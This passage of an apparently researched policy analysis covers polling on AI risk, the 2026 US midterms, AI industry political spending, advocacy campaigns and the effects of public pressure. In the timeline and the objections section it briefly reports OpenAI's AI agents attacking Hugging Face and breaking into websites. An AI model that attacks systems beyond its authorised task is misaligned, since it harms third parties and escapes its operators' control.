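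In the same poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, including 26 per cent who called the risk only moderate. But respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the United States might fall behind, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Irtafax adds that nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the country to stay ahead in AI even if that meant taking risks.

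CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar tension in its poll. Most people wanted slower development but also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are consistent if the United States can slow down and still move faster than China, or if China slows down too. An agreement that slowed both countries and kept the American lead would suit such voters best, but Beijing has the least reason to accept that kind of agreement.

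Competition with China seems to be more persuasive as an argument against slowing down AI than as a goal in itself. AP-NORC asked adults about several government priorities for AI without making them choose between them. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was highly important, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

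In a Pew survey from July, more than a third of Americans named China as the world leader in AI (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). These respondents might see a freeze at current levels as locking in a Chinese advantage.

### Support for international rules, in China and elsewhere

Very few surveys ask Chinese and American citizens the same questions about AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one from December 2025, which covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Agreement that AI needs regulation was strongest in China, Britain and the United States.

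Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. By varying these features, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for AI in warfare.

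The small preference for international rules was absent in the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety over innovation, but so slightly that the result could be due to chance. The proposals didn't specify whether rival countries would comply, so Americans might respond differently to an international rule that inspectors could enforce in China.

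Greater fear of AI may not increase support for restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. In every country, weapons that kill without human control were the least popular of six military uses of AI. But people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to support military uses overall, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that some people think their own army needs a technology if it is dangerous.

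Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell a pollster, and their government doesn't have to win their votes. These surveys suggest that many Chinese citizens would accept strict AI rules, but not that they could make their leaders negotiate such rules with Washington.

### How much AI counted in the midterms

In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and so had reason to want AI to rank higher.

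The congressional midterms followed on 3 November. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that only 1 per cent of respondents to a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI drove their vote. Yet in an NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment that helps explain such different results. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Only 33 per cent of this half said that data centres had influenced them. In the same survey,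 3 per cent named data centres as their most important issue.

People evidently attach some importance to an issue when a pollster mentions it. In the NBC News poll, about nine in ten called government corruption and the cost of living major or crucial, so AI was well behind them even on the more generous measure. The AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters found that about six in ten expected AI to do society more harm than good, but only about a quarter called it crucial to their vote, according to Siewert's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*.

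A small group of voters can still decide a close race. If 1 per cent of voters switch candidates, all in the same direction, the margin changes by two points. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after his advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". Data centres would have decided that race if they had led about 2.5 per cent of voters to switch to Brown. This is possible, but hard to establish because inflation was hurting Republicans across the country.

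Voters were much clearer when they could decide on data centres directly. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, and supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. Other trackers count fewer measures but found the same pattern. Opposition is also stronger when a data centre would be closer to home. New Jersey voters in one poll were evenly split on data centres nationally, but 65 per cent opposed one in their own town.

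These local votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI safety. When TrueDot asked what worried voters most about data centres, 23 per cent said higher electricity bills and 15 per cent said harm from AI. The measures also reached the ballot mainly where people had already organised against a project or feared one, and 21 of them were in Ohio. Opposition may also move data centres instead of stopping them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from a libertarian think tank, notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If more computing power moves abroad, any limit on it will need the consent of more governments.

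### What the industry's money bought

Both sides of the argument over regulation received money from the AI industry. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A rival political group, also called Public First, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million, some of it from Anthropic.

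Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom won, while Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that groups funded by crypto and AI companies had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. That result doesn't clearly measure AI's unpopularity, because crypto companies supplied much of the money and Republicans were losing for other reasons.

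The fight over Bores shows how spending can backfire. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, AI groups were changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties.

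Winning candidates also don't have to do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

### How advocates work

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading developer paused. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement asked for no particular action, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

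Later letters drew more on what people inside the companies knew. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public without retaliation. "Pacing the Frontier", the computer scientists' letter of July 2026, asked for government help with the tools for a slowdown. That request is easier to meet than a demand for an immediate pause, and it addresses the difficulty of verifying compliance, which would make a pause hard to sustain.

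Resignations attract attention because the person leaving gives something up. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, called the risk from current models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also supported Coxon.

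Street protests have been small so far. People demonstrated outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, and a small group held up signs at New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety in October. Both protests were far smaller than the nuclear freeze rally in Central Park.

Campaigns for state laws have achieved more. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A year later he signed a narrower one, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects some employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed Bores's law in December 2025, after the industry won changes to it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

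The industry's supporters have tried to get Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after governors and child-safety groups objected. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The dispute also divided the groups that spent on the midterms, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

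### Which steps public pressure may have caused

The main events came close together, which makes it tempting to see each as the cause of the next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; researchers publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI announces a pause in part of its training |
| Early September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| 8–14 September | Coxon resigns; Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into the Hugging Face attack; Amodei calls for a slowdown; Trump rejects one |
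| Late September | Trump and Xi agree to continue the AI dialogue they arranged in May and to add an incident channel; OpenAI cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra; six companies sign the White House accord |
| October | New York's city council holds its hearing on AI safety |

OpenAI had reasons to pause its training and cancel the release even without protests, because its own systems had failed. It also postponed its stock market listing, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). Public alarm may have made another accident look more damaging, but the accidents alone are enough to explain the decisions.

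Pressure from employees may have influenced Amodei, whose essay came out four days after Coxon's resignation. The Blaze says the warnings prompted the essay, but a detailed three-step plan probably took longer than four days to write, and Amodei had warned about AI for years. AI companies have reason to listen to their researchers because skilled researchers can easily find work with a competitor. Brockman's cancelled donation is clearer evidence of employees' influence than the essay.

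The White House accord is more plausibly a response to public opinion. Trump and the companies signed it five weeks before the midterms, when 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. It let him show concern without slowing the companies down, much as Reagan responded to the freeze campaign with speeches on nuclear war without accepting a freeze. Historians have internal documents to support that reading of Reagan, but nobody has published comparable records about the accord.

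Trump and Xi agreed on the US–China dialogue in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the 2026 incidents can't have caused it, though they may help explain why the two governments added a channel for incidents. California and New York passed their laws before the incidents, so the earlier campaigns did more to bring those laws about. Hawley's investigation is the official step most directly linked to an incident.

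Voters' influence is easiest to see in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition to data centres grew, he said it would stop issuing permits for them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found some permits still going through, and that the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. He changed his policy because of a visible project and an approaching election, but the change did not make AI models safer.

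### Washington still refuses to slow down

None of this has changed the federal government's position on the pace of AI development. Trump answered September's calls for a slowdown by saying he wanted to stay ahead of China. By the end of October, Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI.

The midterms gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Casar wants the new majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority and that Senator Ed Markey promised a large number of subpoenas. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. A committee needs far fewer votes to investigate a company, so Congress may obtain testimony and documents well before it passes a law.

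Congress can hold hearings, attach conditions to spending and show that it would approve a treaty, but the president decides whether to negotiate one with Beijing. Public pressure would therefore have to convince Trump that an agreement would benefit him more than an unrestricted race.

### Objections to relying on public pressure

Public fear of AI may fade before it changes anything. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that opinion on nuclear energy has responded strongly to major events, and opinion on AI could do the same. If companies stopped their AI agents from breaking into websites, people might lose interest while more capable systems became more dangerous, just as protests shrank after nuclear tests moved underground. Advocates can reply that laws stay in force after public concern fades. Developers will have to comply with New York's law in January, even if polls show less concern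 by then.

Voters' demands are also vague. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters weren't angry about one specific thing but felt they were losing control of a world that was changing too fast. He didn't think policymakers had good answers yet. A government can respond to that feeling with almost any measure, including a voluntary accord, so campaigners need to tell voters what would count as success. Politicians can evade a demand to "slow down" more easily than a demand for compulsory tests before release or for a limit on compute that inspectors verify.

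Another problem is that public pressure falls mainly on companies in open societies, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to wait, as Soviet leaders could during the protests against missiles in Europe. The Sanders–Casar pause, as announced, would depend on a new American regulator, not on whether China accepted similar limits. Its supporters could reply that American companies are ahead and build some of the most dangerous systems, so slowing them would reduce the risk even if China did nothing. That argument is reasonable for a short pause but weaker for one long enough to let China take the lead. A campaign for mutual limits would avoid much of this problem but would have to persuade an American public that has no clear preference for international rules.

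Campaigns may also turn AI safety into a party issue. In January, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to tell Fox News that AI was moving too quickly. In the three autumn polls that published party figures, the gap on similar questions was 22 to 27 points. Different wording may explain some of the increase, but Democrats also attacked Trump in the midterms for resisting regulation. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so it would almost certainly need Republican votes.

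Republicans and Democrats haven't fully split over AI yet. Hawley is a Republican, and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. A CBS News exit poll found that 62 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of adults chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Campaigners from either party could still win over voters from the other, but this may get harder once the new Congress starts voting on AI bills and people learn which side their own party is on.
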